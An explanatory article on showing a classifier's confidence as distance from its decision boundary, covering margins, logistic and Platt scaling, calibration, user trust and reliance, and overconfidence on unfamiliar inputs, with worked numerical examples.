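# Showing a classifier's confidence as distance from its decision boundary, and whether users can interpret it

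## What a decision boundary is, and what it means to show confidence

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. A case is a single item, such as an email, a photograph of a mole, or a patient's record. The classes are the possible answers, such as "spam" and "not spam". Programmers rarely write the sorting rule themselves. Instead, a training procedure fits the rule to past cases with known answers, and the classifier then applies it to new ones.

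Most classifiers compute a number to reach their answer, and designers of decision aids often show users some version of it. This displayed confidence may be a percentage, a word such as "likely", or a picture of how far the case lies from the point where the answer would change. According to *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), the decision maker is supposed to use the value to judge how much to trust each prediction. Whether people can do so depends on what the number means and how they interpret it.

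### Two patients and a line

Suppose a clinic measures every patient's blood pressure and blood sugar. These are the features, the properties of a case that the classifier uses. On a chart with blood pressure on the horizontal axis and blood sugar on the vertical axis, each patient is a dot. A simple classifier is a straight line across this chart, with "high risk" on one side and "low risk" on the other. The line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's decision changes from one class to another. With hundreds of features, the boundary can't be drawn, and a more flexible classifier can make it curved, but it still separates the classes.

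The line comes from arithmetic. Suppose the classifier adds a patient's blood pressure to half the blood sugar and subtracts 200 (the weights are invented). The result is the score, the raw number a classifier computes for a case before turning it into a decision or a probability. The classifier then compares the score with a threshold, the cut-off at which the decision changes, here zero. Anna has a blood pressure of 142 and a blood sugar of 120, so her score is 142 + 60 − 200 = 2. Boris has 180 and 200, so his score is 180 + 100 − 200 = 80. Both scores are above zero, so both patients get the label "high risk".

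Anna and Boris have the same label, but it would take a much smaller change to flip Anna's. If her blood pressure had been three points lower, her score would have been −1 and her label "low risk". Boris's blood pressure would have to fall by more than 80 points, with his blood sugar unchanged, before his label changed. Showing distance from the boundary is meant to convey this difference. The distance is the length of the smallest change to a case that would put it on the boundary. That length depends on how blood pressure and blood sugar are scaled relative to each other, since a point of one is not equivalent to a point of the other.

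Many classifiers also convert the score into a predicted probability, which is their estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a case is to belong to a class. The threshold can then be a probability too. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for developers, gives the example of a spam filter that assigns one email a probability of 0.99 and another 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95. A company might well prefer the stricter setting, because losing a legitimate email can do more harm than letting some spam through.

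Moving the threshold moves the boundary but does not change the predicted probabilities. A third email has a predicted spam probability of 0.94. Under the strict setting, it falls just on the "not spam" side, so the filter delivers it to the inbox even though the classifier's estimate is that it is almost certainly spam. Distance from the boundary therefore shows how close the decision was at the chosen threshold. With two classes, this matches uncertainty about the class only when the threshold is one half.

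### From "hard to flip" to "likely to be right"

Everything said so far about Anna and Boris describes the classifier, and would hold even if the boundary were in entirely the wrong place. But a user who learns that Boris lies far from the boundary will probably also conclude that the classifier is more likely to be right about Boris than about Anna.

There is some justification for treating distance from the boundary as confidence. Near the boundary, an ordinary measurement error is enough to change the label. If the boundary is well placed, patients who will fall ill and patients who will stay well also have similar readings near it, so mistakes should cluster there. Both problems should lessen as distance from the boundary increases.

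This argument depends, though, on the line being well placed and on the training data having included patients like the one being classified. Boris may lie far from the line because his readings are strange, and *MACEst* (2021) points out that a classifier will confidently label a point far from the boundary even if it resembles nothing in the training data. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) warns more generally that a higher confidence score does not necessarily mean a higher chance of being correct. The claim that a label that is hard to flip is likely to be right therefore needs to be tested for each classifier and for the kinds of case it will meet.

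Some displays separate the classifier's prediction from how familiar the image is. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK a series of skin-lesion images, each with a heat map of influential pixels and two scores from 0 to 100. A higher melanoma score meant a greater likelihood of melanoma, while the reliability score measured how well the image matched the classifier's training images. The researchers deliberately included cases where the cues conflicted, such as a melanoma score of 98 with a reliability score of 11. Users who saw only the 98 would not have known that the image was a poor match for the training images.

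### What it takes for "80%" to mean 80%

A predicted probability is calibrated if it matches how often the labels given that probability are right. Suppose a classifier labels 100 patients and gives each label a predicted probability of 0.8. If about 80 of the labels are right, the classifier is calibrated at 0.8. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and if 95 are right, it is underconfident.

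Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the same count of 80 in 100 and write the general condition as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1. Here Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence in the prediction. The condition means that among all predictions made with confidence p, the share that are right is p. Nobody can check this on a single patient, because one right or wrong label cannot show whether 0.8 was the correct confidence for Anna. Testers instead group predictions of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right.

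Calibration varies from one classifier to the next. Guo and colleagues compared two neural networks on a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. They concluded that modern networks were poorly calibrated. Four years later, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, and concluded that a network's architecture mattered a good deal. A designer who wants to display a probability therefore has to measure the calibration of the model in use.

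A calibrated confidence value is not necessarily useful. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that always returns 0.5 on a task where the two classes are equally common. This classifier is perfectly calibrated because it is right half the time, but it gives Anna's case and Boris's the same value. A useful confidence value has to be high for cases the classifier mostly gets right and low for cases it often gets wrong.

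A distance cannot be calibrated in this sense because "80 points from the line" is not an estimate of how often such labels are right. We can require only that the share of correct labels rise as the raw distance grows.

### Trust and reliance

The display is meant to change the user's behaviour, and the terms for describing that change come from research on people who operate automatic machinery, which predates today's classifiers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review, treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which for a classifier means following the system's decision. Trust and reliance often go together, but an operator may trust a machine and have no time to switch it on, or distrust it and use it anyway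 because there is no alternative.

Following a decision is good or bad depending on whether the decision is right, which gives four outcomes:

| | User follows the decision | User rejects the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **System is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong. In Lee and See's example, the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Under-reliance is rejecting the system when it is right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis.

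The table has a known weakness when the user already agrees with the classifier. If a doctor has decided that Boris is at high risk and the classifier then gives the same label, the table counts this as appropriate reliance, although the doctor may have ignored the screen. Many experiments therefore record the user's own answer first, then show the system's decision and ask for a final answer. According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), researchers can infer reliance only where the first answer and the system's advice differ. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the simpler scheme in the table and ten used measures that take the first answer into account.

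Trust calibration means that users trust the system more when it is more likely to be right. This differs from raising trust, and the two aims can conflict. A display that made every user trust every label more would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. Lee and See advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

A calculation in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that how often users follow a system is a poor measure of how well they rely on it. Suppose a system is right in 66 of 99 cases, each with two possible answers, and a user follows it in 66 cases. If the user follows the 66 right decisions and overrules the 33 wrong ones, all the final answers are correct. If the user follows all 33 wrong decisions and only 33 of the right ones, a third of the final answers are correct. A confidence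 display is meant to help users choose which decisions to follow.

The user's trust therefore has to vary from case to case. Someone who knows that a system is right 70% of the time, and assumes every label has a 70% chance of being right, has matched their trust to the system's average but still cannot tell a good label from a bad one. Lee and See use a separate term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, applied the idea to individual predictions, which is the level at which confidence is displayed.

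Trust is hard to measure. Participants in the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues struggled to distinguish between how much they trusted a prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. Researchers can observe behaviour instead, but Benk and Sokol (2026) note in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are then measured in largely the same way. They also object that the whole idea presupposes a known right answer. A hiker can check which of two paths is shorter, for example, but not which would have spared her an injury. The objection is weaker for classifiers whose labels can later be verified, as they can in most experiments on displayed confidence.

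### Three questions, and the studies that can answer them

Whether a confidence value is worth showing to users depends on whether it tracks correctness, whether they understand it, and whether they make better decisions with it.

Calibrating a model's confidence does not necessarily change people's decisions or their trust in the model. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed non-experts a model's calibrated predictions. Calibration alone did not bring people's decisions into line with the predictions. That took a further correction based on prospect theory, an account from behavioural economics of how people weigh risks and probabilities. Even then, participants' reported trust in the model did not change. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing confidence for each prediction could help people calibrate their trust, but cautioned that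 better joint decisions may also require the person to know things that make up for the system's errors. If the user is unsure about the same patients the classifier gets wrong, a low confidence value warns her but does not give her a better basis for deciding.

Testing the classifier on cases with known answers measures correctness. These tests don't need human participants, and they don't show how users will interpret the confidence number.

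To find out whether people understand a display, researchers need comprehension tests, in which they ask people what the display does and does not tell them. For example, a test can check whether a user who sees Boris far from the line knows that only a large change would alter his label, or whether she thinks the distance guarantees that the label is right. Interviews and surveys record what people want from a confidence value and what they believe they understand, and people can be wrong about both.

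Only experiments that record users' decisions can show whether a confidence display improves them. In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign people to see the confidence value or not, then compare how often each group follows the classifier when it is right and when it is wrong, and how accurate each group's final answers are. In a variant, they show deliberately misleading confidence values to test whether users notice and adjust or keep following them.

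## How distance from the boundary becomes a confidence value

Anna's score of 2 and Boris's score of 80 need one more calculation to become distances from the boundary. Boris would reach the boundary if his blood pressure alone fell by 80 points, or if his blood pressure fell by 64 points and his blood sugar by 32. If a point of blood pressure and a point of blood sugar count as the same length, the combined change is about 72 points long. No shorter change would reach the boundary, so his distance from it is about 72.

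Smaller numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. Take an invented classifier with two features, x₁ and x₂, and this score:

score = 1.2 × x₁ + 1.6 × x₂ − 1

The classifier labels a case "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. Case A has the feature values (1.5, 0.75), so its score is 1.8 + 1.2 − 1 = 2.0. Case B has the values (0.5, 0.5), so its score is 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4. The classifier labels both cases "positive".

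### From the score to a distance

Textbooks write the score as w·x + b, where w is the list of weights (1.2, 1.6), x is the list of feature values, and b is the constant −1. The term w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature value. The weights can also be drawn as an arrow on the chart, 1.2 units across and 1.6 units up. By Pythagoras, the length of the arrow, ‖w‖, is √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2.

The arrow is perpendicular to the boundary. Every point on the boundary has a score of zero, so moving along it leaves the score unchanged. Moving in the arrow's direction raises the score fastest. The shortest path from a positive case to the boundary runs directly opposite to the arrow.

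Ma and Ng (2026), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, the notes for a Stanford course on machine learning, turn this into a formula. Start at x and move a length d against the arrow. The end point is x − d·w/‖w‖, and because it lies on the boundary, its score must be zero:

w·(x − d·w/‖w‖) + b = 0

Since w·w equals ‖w‖², this reduces to w·x + b − d‖w‖ = 0, and therefore

d = (w·x + b)/‖w‖

The distance is the score divided by the length of the arrow. Case A lies 2.0/2 = 1.0 from the boundary and case B lies 0.4/2 = 0.2 from it. The result is a signed distance, positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. A display can drop the sign, since the label already shows which side the case is on.

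The shortest route from A to the boundary lowers x₁ by 0.6 and x₂ by 0.8 and ends at (0.9, −0.05). If x₂ can't be negative, as with a weight or a count, no real case could have those values, but the formula doesn't account for this.

Machine-learning texts discuss the same quantities under the name "margin". The functional margin is the score multiplied by the true label, which is +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The geometric margin is the functional margin divided by ‖w‖, so it equals the signed distance multiplied by the true label. If A's true label is positive, its functional margin is 2.0 and its geometric margin is 1.0. If its true label is negative, the classifier is wrong and the margins are −2.0 and −1.0. Users see a distance of 1.0 in both cases, because the true label isn't known at the moment of decision.

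An earlier edition of the course notes, *CS229 Lecture Notes* (Ng and Ma, 2019), explains why the functional margin is a poor measure of confidence for a classifier that outputs only a label. Doubling both weights and the constant raises A's score to 4.0 and B's to 0.8, but the boundary stays where it was and no label changes. Repeated doubling would make the scores as large as anyone liked. The distance does not change, because ‖w‖ doubles too, so A's distance is 4.0/4, which is still 1.0.

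Support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers trained to maximise the geometric margin, use this freedom. In the simplest version, training places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training cases and scales the weights so that those cases score exactly 1 or −1. If the invented classifier were an SVM of this kind, A's score of 2.0 would mean that A lies twice as far from the boundary as the nearest training cases. When no straight line separates the classes, training allows some cases to lie closer to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, but penalises them.

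### From the distance to a probability

Logistic regression is a classifier that converts its score directly into a predicted probability of the positive class:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−score))

Here, exp(−score) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power of minus the score. The formula produces an S-shaped curve that passes through 0.5 when the score is zero, flattening towards 1 as the score rises and towards 0 as it falls. It gives 0.88 for A and 0.60 for B.

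The link with distance is easiest to see through the odds, which are the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative". Rearranging the formula gives p/(1 − p) = exp(score), so the natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, is simply the score. A's odds are about 7.4 to 1, and the logarithm of 7.4 is 2.0. Because the score is ‖w‖ times the distance, it follows that

log-odds = ‖w‖ × d, and p = 1/(1 + exp(−‖w‖ × d))

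In logistic regression, the predicted probability depends on a case's distance from the boundary and on a steepness, ‖w‖, which is set in training and is the same for every case. The steepness is large if the labels in the training data switch abruptly at the boundary and small if the two classes overlap over a wide band.

Doubling the weights and the constant makes the probability curve steeper but leaves every distance unchanged. A's predicted probability rises from 0.88 to 0.98 at a distance of 1.0, and B's rises from 0.60 to 0.69 at a distance of 0.2. A user who saw only labels and distances could not tell the two classifiers apart, although the original gives A about a 12% chance of being negative and the doubled one about 2%.

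Changing a feature's units, by contrast, changes the distance but not the probability. Suppose the clinic records the first feature in units ten times smaller, as if it switched from centimetres to millimetres. A's first value becomes 15 instead of 1.5, and the matching weight becomes 0.12 instead of 1.2. Their product is the same, so the score is still 2.0 and the probability 0.88. But ‖w‖ shrinks to √(0.0144 + 2.56), about 1.60, so A's distance is now about 1.25.

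| Version of the classifier | A: distance | A: probability | B: distance | B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Weights and constant doubled | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| First feature in units ten times smaller | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The clinic's switch in units altered the smallest change that would bring the patient to the boundary, although the patient and the decision stayed the same. In the old units, that change lowered the first feature by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. In the new units, it lowers the second by 1.24 and barely alters the first, because a one-unit step in the first feature now has so little effect.

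A user therefore can't interpret "1.0 from the boundary" without knowing the units and having something to compare the number with. Comparisons between cases stay the same when the units change. With a straight boundary, A is five times as far away as B in every row of the table, because switching units divides both scores by the same new ‖w‖. A designer could use such comparisons to supply a scale, for example by telling the user that A lies farther from the boundary than 70% of past cases.

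Another remedy is to divide the change in each feature by how much that feature usually varies. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) does this with the median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between a case's value and the middle value, and then adds up the results for all features. If the first feature typically varies by 0.5, a change of 0.6 counts as 1.2. In units ten times smaller, the change is 6 and the typical variation is 5, which still gives 1.2. The units cancel out, but the distance now depends on which cases were used to calculate the deviation. For the same change, a clinic with varied patients would get a shorter distance than one whose patients were all alike.

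The formulas above also assume a threshold of one half. Under the spam filter's strict threshold of 0.95, the boundary would lie where the score is log(0.95/0.05), about 2.94. Case A would then fall on the negative side, 0.47 from the boundary, although its probability would still be 0.88. Converting between distance and probability therefore requires knowing the threshold as well.

### Platt scaling

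An SVM has a score but no probability. Platt (1999) proposed a way to add one in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, and the method now carries his name. It leaves the trained SVM alone and puts a second, much smaller model on top:

p = 1/(1 + exp(α × f + β))

Here f is the SVM's score, and α and β are constants that Platt scaling chooses (Platt calls them A and B). With α = −1 and β = 0, the formula gives the logistic regression curve.

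1. Set aside about 30% of the cases with known answers, and train the SVM on the rest.
2. Run the trained SVM on the cases set aside, and note each one's score and true label.
3. Replace the true labels with targets slightly short of certainty. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative cases, the target t is (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for a positive case and 1/(N₋ + 2) for a negative one. With 30 positives and 70 negatives, the targets are 0.97 and 0.014.
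4. Find the α and β that make the sum of −[t × log(p) + (1 − t) × log(1 − p)] over all these cases as small as possible. The sum grows fastest when p is close to certainty and the label is the opposite.

For a new case, the program computes the score f and puts it into the formula.

The curve is fitted on held-out cases because the scores of the training cases, though simpler to use, are unrepresentative. Training fixes the scores of cases on the edge of the margin at exactly 1 or −1, but nothing holds new cases to those values. When data are too scarce to hold out 30%, Platt instead splits the cases into three parts, trains an SVM on two and scores the third, and repeats this for each part, so that every case is scored by an SVM that was not trained on it.

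The S-shaped curve assumes that the log-odds are a linear function of the score. Platt chose it because it fitted the distribution of scores in his data. An earlier method fitted a bell curve to the scores of each class and calculated the probability from the two curves. That probability could fall as the score rose, so a case farther from the boundary could get a lower probability than one closer in. With Platt's curve, the probability always rises with the score as long as α is negative, which it is whenever higher scores go with more positives. Every probability from Platt scaling therefore assumes that cases farther from the boundary are more certain, so the fitted curve is not evidence that they are.

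Platt scaling can also contradict the SVM's label. Suppose cases A and B came from an SVM with scores of 2.0 and 0.4, and the fitting gave α = −0.5 and β = 0.3. Then A has a predicted probability of 0.67 and B one of 0.475. The SVM labels B "positive" because its score is above zero, but the probability beside the label would be below one half. The curve crosses 0.5 at a score of 0.6, so a designer has to either show the contradiction or move the decision threshold from zero to 0.6.

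The software that does the fitting can also affect the percentage. Lin, Lin and Weng reported in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (2007) that Platt's procedure for the fourth step contained an error and could produce numbers too large for the computer. They corrected the error and compared the procedure with their own on two data sets, using 110 settings of the SVM for each. On one data set the results were equally good. On the other, Platt's procedure sometimes failed to find good constants and caused an average of 589 overflow errors, while theirs caused none. The widely used SVM program LIBSVM adopted their version.

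The method does not require an SVM. *Probability calibration*, a guide to the programming library scikit-learn, describes the general approach as fitting a "calibrator" that maps a classifier's output to a probability. That output may be a raw score or a probability that needs correcting.

### Several classes and neural networks

With more than two classes, a case can be close to one boundary and far from another. A common summary is the margin of confidence, which is the highest predicted class probability minus the second highest. It differs from both the functional and the geometric margin, and it can be computed without the true label.

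With two classes, the margin of confidence adds no information to the higher probability, p, because it always equals 2p − 1. The margin is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 for A and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for B. A case exactly on the boundary has a probability of 0.5 but a margin of 0, so the two scales start at different points.

With three or more classes, the margin of confidence, which is the difference between the two highest probabilities, can distinguish cases that have the same top probability. Suppose a classifier gives one skin image a probability of 0.50 for a mole, 0.45 for melanoma and 0.05 for a wart. It gives another image 0.50 for a mole and 0.10 for each of five other conditions. The top probability is 0.50 for both images, but the margin is 0.05 for the first and 0.40 for the second. A doctor would want to know that melanoma was a close second for the first image, but the margin alone doesn't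 show which class came second.

Researchers also use the margin of confidence to decide which unlabelled cases to send to a human annotator. Le and colleagues list it with three other measures used for this purpose: the top probability, the ratio of the top two probabilities, and entropy, which measures how the probability is spread over all the classes. All four rank cases by certainty in the same order when there are two classes, but the order can differ when there are more.

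Distances can be computed for neural networks too, at least for the last step of the calculation. A typical network passes an image through many layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer takes the final list, h, and computes one score per class, z₁ = w₁·h + b₁ for class 1, z₂ = w₂·h + b₂ for class 2, and so on. The class with the highest score wins. The boundary between classes 1 and 2 is where the two scores are equal, which means

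(w₁ − w₂)·h + (b₁ − b₂) = 0

This is a straight boundary again, with w₁ − w₂ in the place of w, so the earlier formula gives the distance:

d = (z₁ − z₂)/‖w₁ − w₂‖

If the network converts its scores into probabilities with softmax, which divides each exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all classes, the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is z₁ − z₂. As in logistic regression, this equals the distance from the boundary between the two classes multiplied by a steepness, here ‖w₁ − w₂‖. Each pair of classes has its own steepness, so the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second most probable class.

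Suppose the scores for three classes are 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The probabilities are then 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07, and the margin of confidence is 0.71. If ‖w₁ − w₂‖ is 5 and ‖w₁ − w₃‖ is 10, the boundary with class 2 is 0.40 away and the boundary with class 3 is 0.25 away. The smallest change to h that alters the decision would switch it to class 3, which has the lowest probability.

Another drawback of showing this distance to users is that it measures a change to h, a list of internal numbers they never see. A short step in h may correspond to a large change in the photograph or to a change in only a few pixels. SVMs with curved boundaries have the same problem. They produce a curve by adding extra features, such as the square and cube of a measurement, and drawing a straight boundary in the enlarged space. The distance formula still works, but it gives a length in the enlarged space. According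 to Ng and Ma, one common choice, the Gaussian kernel, corresponds to infinitely many extra features.

### The smallest change on a curved boundary

When the boundary is curved, measuring distance in the input's own units, such as blood pressure or pixel values, requires finding the smallest change to the case that flips the decision. There is generally no formula for this, so a program has to search. Unless the search is exhaustive, it may miss a smaller change that also flips the decision. The reported distance is then too large, and the decision looks harder to flip than it is.

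When a classifier's boundary is curved, two cases at the same distance from it can get different probabilities, which doesn't happen with a straight boundary and a single steepness. Suppose the score is x₁² + x₂² − 1, so that the boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with "positive" outside and "negative" inside. Cases at (2, 0) and (0, 0) are both exactly 1 from the boundary, but their scores are 3 and −1. The logistic formula gives the outer case a probability of 0.95 for its label and the inner case 0.73. A display of distance and a display of probability can therefore rank the same two cases differently.

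The search for the smallest change also produces a counterfactual explanation, which describes how a person's case would have had to differ to get a different decision. Le and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning $30,000 and tells them that an income of $45,000 would have been enough. The explanation is the change in income, and the distance is the size of that change, $15,000.

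Le and colleagues adapted the search to explain the confidence value instead of the label. Their program looks for a small change that moves the confidence above or below a chosen level without changing the decision. In one example, the classifier predicts that a man in a service job earns less than $50,000, with a confidence of 57.8%. If his occupation were "manager", the prediction would be the same but the confidence would fall to 30.1%.

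These percentages are margins of confidence. They can't be the winning class's probabilities, because one of them is 30.1%, and with two classes the winning class's probability is never below 50%. A margin of 57.8% corresponds to a predicted probability of 78.9%, and a margin of 30.1% to about 65%. Someone who took "30.1%" for the chance that the prediction was right would conclude that it was probably wrong, although the classifier's estimate of that chance was about 65%.

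### Forms a display can take

All of these quantities reach the user as a number, a word or a picture. Here is how the original two-feature classifier might present cases A and B:

| Display | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | 1.0 from the boundary | 0.2 from the boundary |
| Percentage | 88% positive | 60% positive |
| Frequency | 88 out of 100 cases with this score are positive | 60 out of 100 cases with this score are positive |
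| Bar | 88% full | 60% full |
| Word label | "Likely" | "Uncertain" |
| Map of the boundary | A dot well clear of the line | A dot close to the line |
| What would have to change | Negative if x₁ were 0.6 lower and x₂ 0.8 lower | Negative if x₁ were 0.12 lower and x₂ 0.16 lower |

The raw distance keeps the order of the cases and shows how close each decision was at the threshold in use. It also preserves differences among cases far from the boundary. In this classifier, cases at distances of 3 and 4 have probabilities of 99.75% and 99.97%, which a screen that rounds to whole numbers would show as 100%. But the distance has no natural maximum, no familiar unit and no stated relation to how likely the classifier is to be right.

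A percentage is familiar and has fixed endpoints, and users can compare percentages across classifiers if each classifier is calibrated. But a percentage doesn't show the features or the threshold, and without the threshold a user can't tell whether "88%" was a close call. It also doesn't show which quantity it measures. In the income example, "confidence: 76%" and "confidence: 88%" could both correctly describe case A.

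A frequency gives the same number but has to name the group it refers to, which makes the claim easier to check and easier to get wrong. "88 out of 100 cases with this score" describes past results, and it is true only if someone has counted them or the classifier is well calibrated. Shortening it to "88 out of 100 patients like you" changes the claim, because patients with the same score may have little else in common.

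Bars are less exact than numbers but quicker to compare, and how confident they look depends heavily on the value at which they start. B's bar is 60% full, which makes the decision look fairly safe, but B lies close to the boundary, and a winning class's bar can never be empty. With the same classifier and cases, a bar showing the margin of confidence would be 76% full for A and 20% full for B.

Word labels discard the most information. The designer has to pick cut-offs, and a user who sees only the words doesn't know where they are. If "likely" starts at 70% and "very likely" at 90%, a case at 71% gets the same word as one at 89%, while cases at 89% and 91% get different words. But words avoid implying precision that the classifier may not have, and a designer can set the cut-offs to match what users should do next, such as asking for a second opinion.

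A map shows the user more than a single number can, including which side of the boundary a case is on, how far away the boundary is and in which direction, and, if the designer plots past cases, whether any are nearby. With two features, the map is exact except for the choice of scale, because stretching one axis, like changing its units, moves some cases farther from the boundary. With hundreds of features, the designer has to reduce the data to two dimensions or hold most features fixed, and a case that looks far from the boundary may be close to it in a direction the map leaves out.

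Showing what would have to change for the classifier to decide differently keeps the features and their units, so users don't have to interpret a distance without a scale. "Your income would have to be $15,000 higher" needs no further explanation. But this method leaves out the probability and usually shows only one of many changes that would work. That change can also be impossible, as it is for case A if x₂ can't be negative, unless the designer restricts the search to values that can occur.

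Le and colleagues designed two versions of this display for their confidence explanations. One is a table that lists the original case beside a few alternatives and fills in only the values that differ. The other is a graph of confidence against a single feature, with the others held fixed. The table can show several features changing at once, while the graph makes it easier to see where confidence is highest and lowest and whether it is rising or falling.

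## When a case lies far from the boundary and the decision is still wrong

A display can show the correct distance from the boundary for a case that the classifier has mislabeled. Some of these errors are unavoidable. If the two-feature classifier from the previous section is well calibrated, its label is right for 99.75% of cases at a distance of 3 and wrong for about one in 400. The problem is more serious when a large distance makes a label look far more certain than the evidence supports.

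Distance from the boundary tracks correctness under three conditions. The classifier must have the right form, which for a straight boundary means that the true log-odds rise steadily with distance from the line. The case must resemble the training data, because the line was fitted to known answers only for cases like those. If the display converts distance into a percentage, that probability must also be calibrated. When all three conditions hold and the threshold is one half, the chance that a label is right starts at 50% on the boundary and rises with distance.

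A classifier's boundary can have the wrong form even for ordinary patients. Suppose that very high and very low blood pressure are both dangerous. A linear classifier that uses only blood pressure has a single cut-off, so it can label only one end of the range "high risk". If it labels the high end that way, a patient with dangerously low pressure is labelled "low risk" and lies farther from the boundary than most healthy people. Collecting data from more patients would not help, because no single cut-off can separate both dangerous ends from the healthy middle.

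### Cases unlike anything in the training data

The two-feature classifier computes 1.2 × x₁ + 1.6 × x₂ − 1. Suppose none of its training patients had a value above 3 on either feature, and a new case, C, has the values (8, 8). C's score is 9.6 + 12.8 − 1 = 21.4, so its distance from the boundary is 10.7, more than ten times that of case A. The predicted probability that the label "positive" is wrong is about one in two billion.

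No patient in the training data supports that figure. It comes from extending the line, and the steepness fitted around it, far beyond the last known case. C may have a rare condition that reverses the usual pattern, or a nurse may have typed the values in the wrong units, and the formula gives the same answer in both cases.

A more flexible classifier can have the same problem. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a large family of neural networks. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input, as in the two-feature classifier.

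The proof moves an input outwards along a ray by multiplying it by a growing number α. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, the gap between the highest class score and each of the others grows in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of the highest-scoring class approaches 1. This happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the outer region. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition.

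They also measured how far out an input has to be for the network's confidence to reach 99.9%, starting from images of random noise and increasing α. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled-up inputs were no longer valid images, because their pixel values exceeded the maximum. But when the researchers cut the values back to the permitted range, each of the four networks tested still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%.

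Real but unfamiliar images gave a less extreme result. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test photographs and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. This drop was too small to be much use as a warning, because a cut-off that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Training the network to give low confidence on noise images cut its average confidence on house numbers to 0.26. The same training left its average confidence unchanged at 0.76 on photographs from a closely related collection with different classes.

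Later networks have done better when the images are degraded but still show familiar things. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on versions degraded by fog, blur and other corruptions. As the corruption worsened, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew in the older networks but shrank in three newer ones. The newer networks had been underconfident on clean images, and corruption lowered their accuracy towards the confidence they reported. When the researchers retrained networks on skin-lesion images and corrupted those, however, the gap grew along with the error rate in every network.

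### The right order with the wrong percentage

Suppose that the two-feature classifier's original probabilities were calibrated, but that a clinic uses the version with doubled weights and constant, which has the same distances and a steeper probability curve. The clinic tests 1,000 cases at three distances from the boundary:

| Distance | Cases | Average confidence | Labels that are right | Gap |
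|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 69% | 60% | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 300 | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| 1.0 | 500 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

The classifier is right more often on cases farther from the boundary, so the distances rank the groups correctly and don't mislead a doctor who sees nothing else. But a doctor who is shown "98%" will expect 2 errors in 100 cases, when there are actually 12.

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average of the gaps, with each group of predictions, or bin, weighted by its size:

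ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. For the clinic, the ECE is 0.2 × 9 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.3 percentage points, or 0.113.

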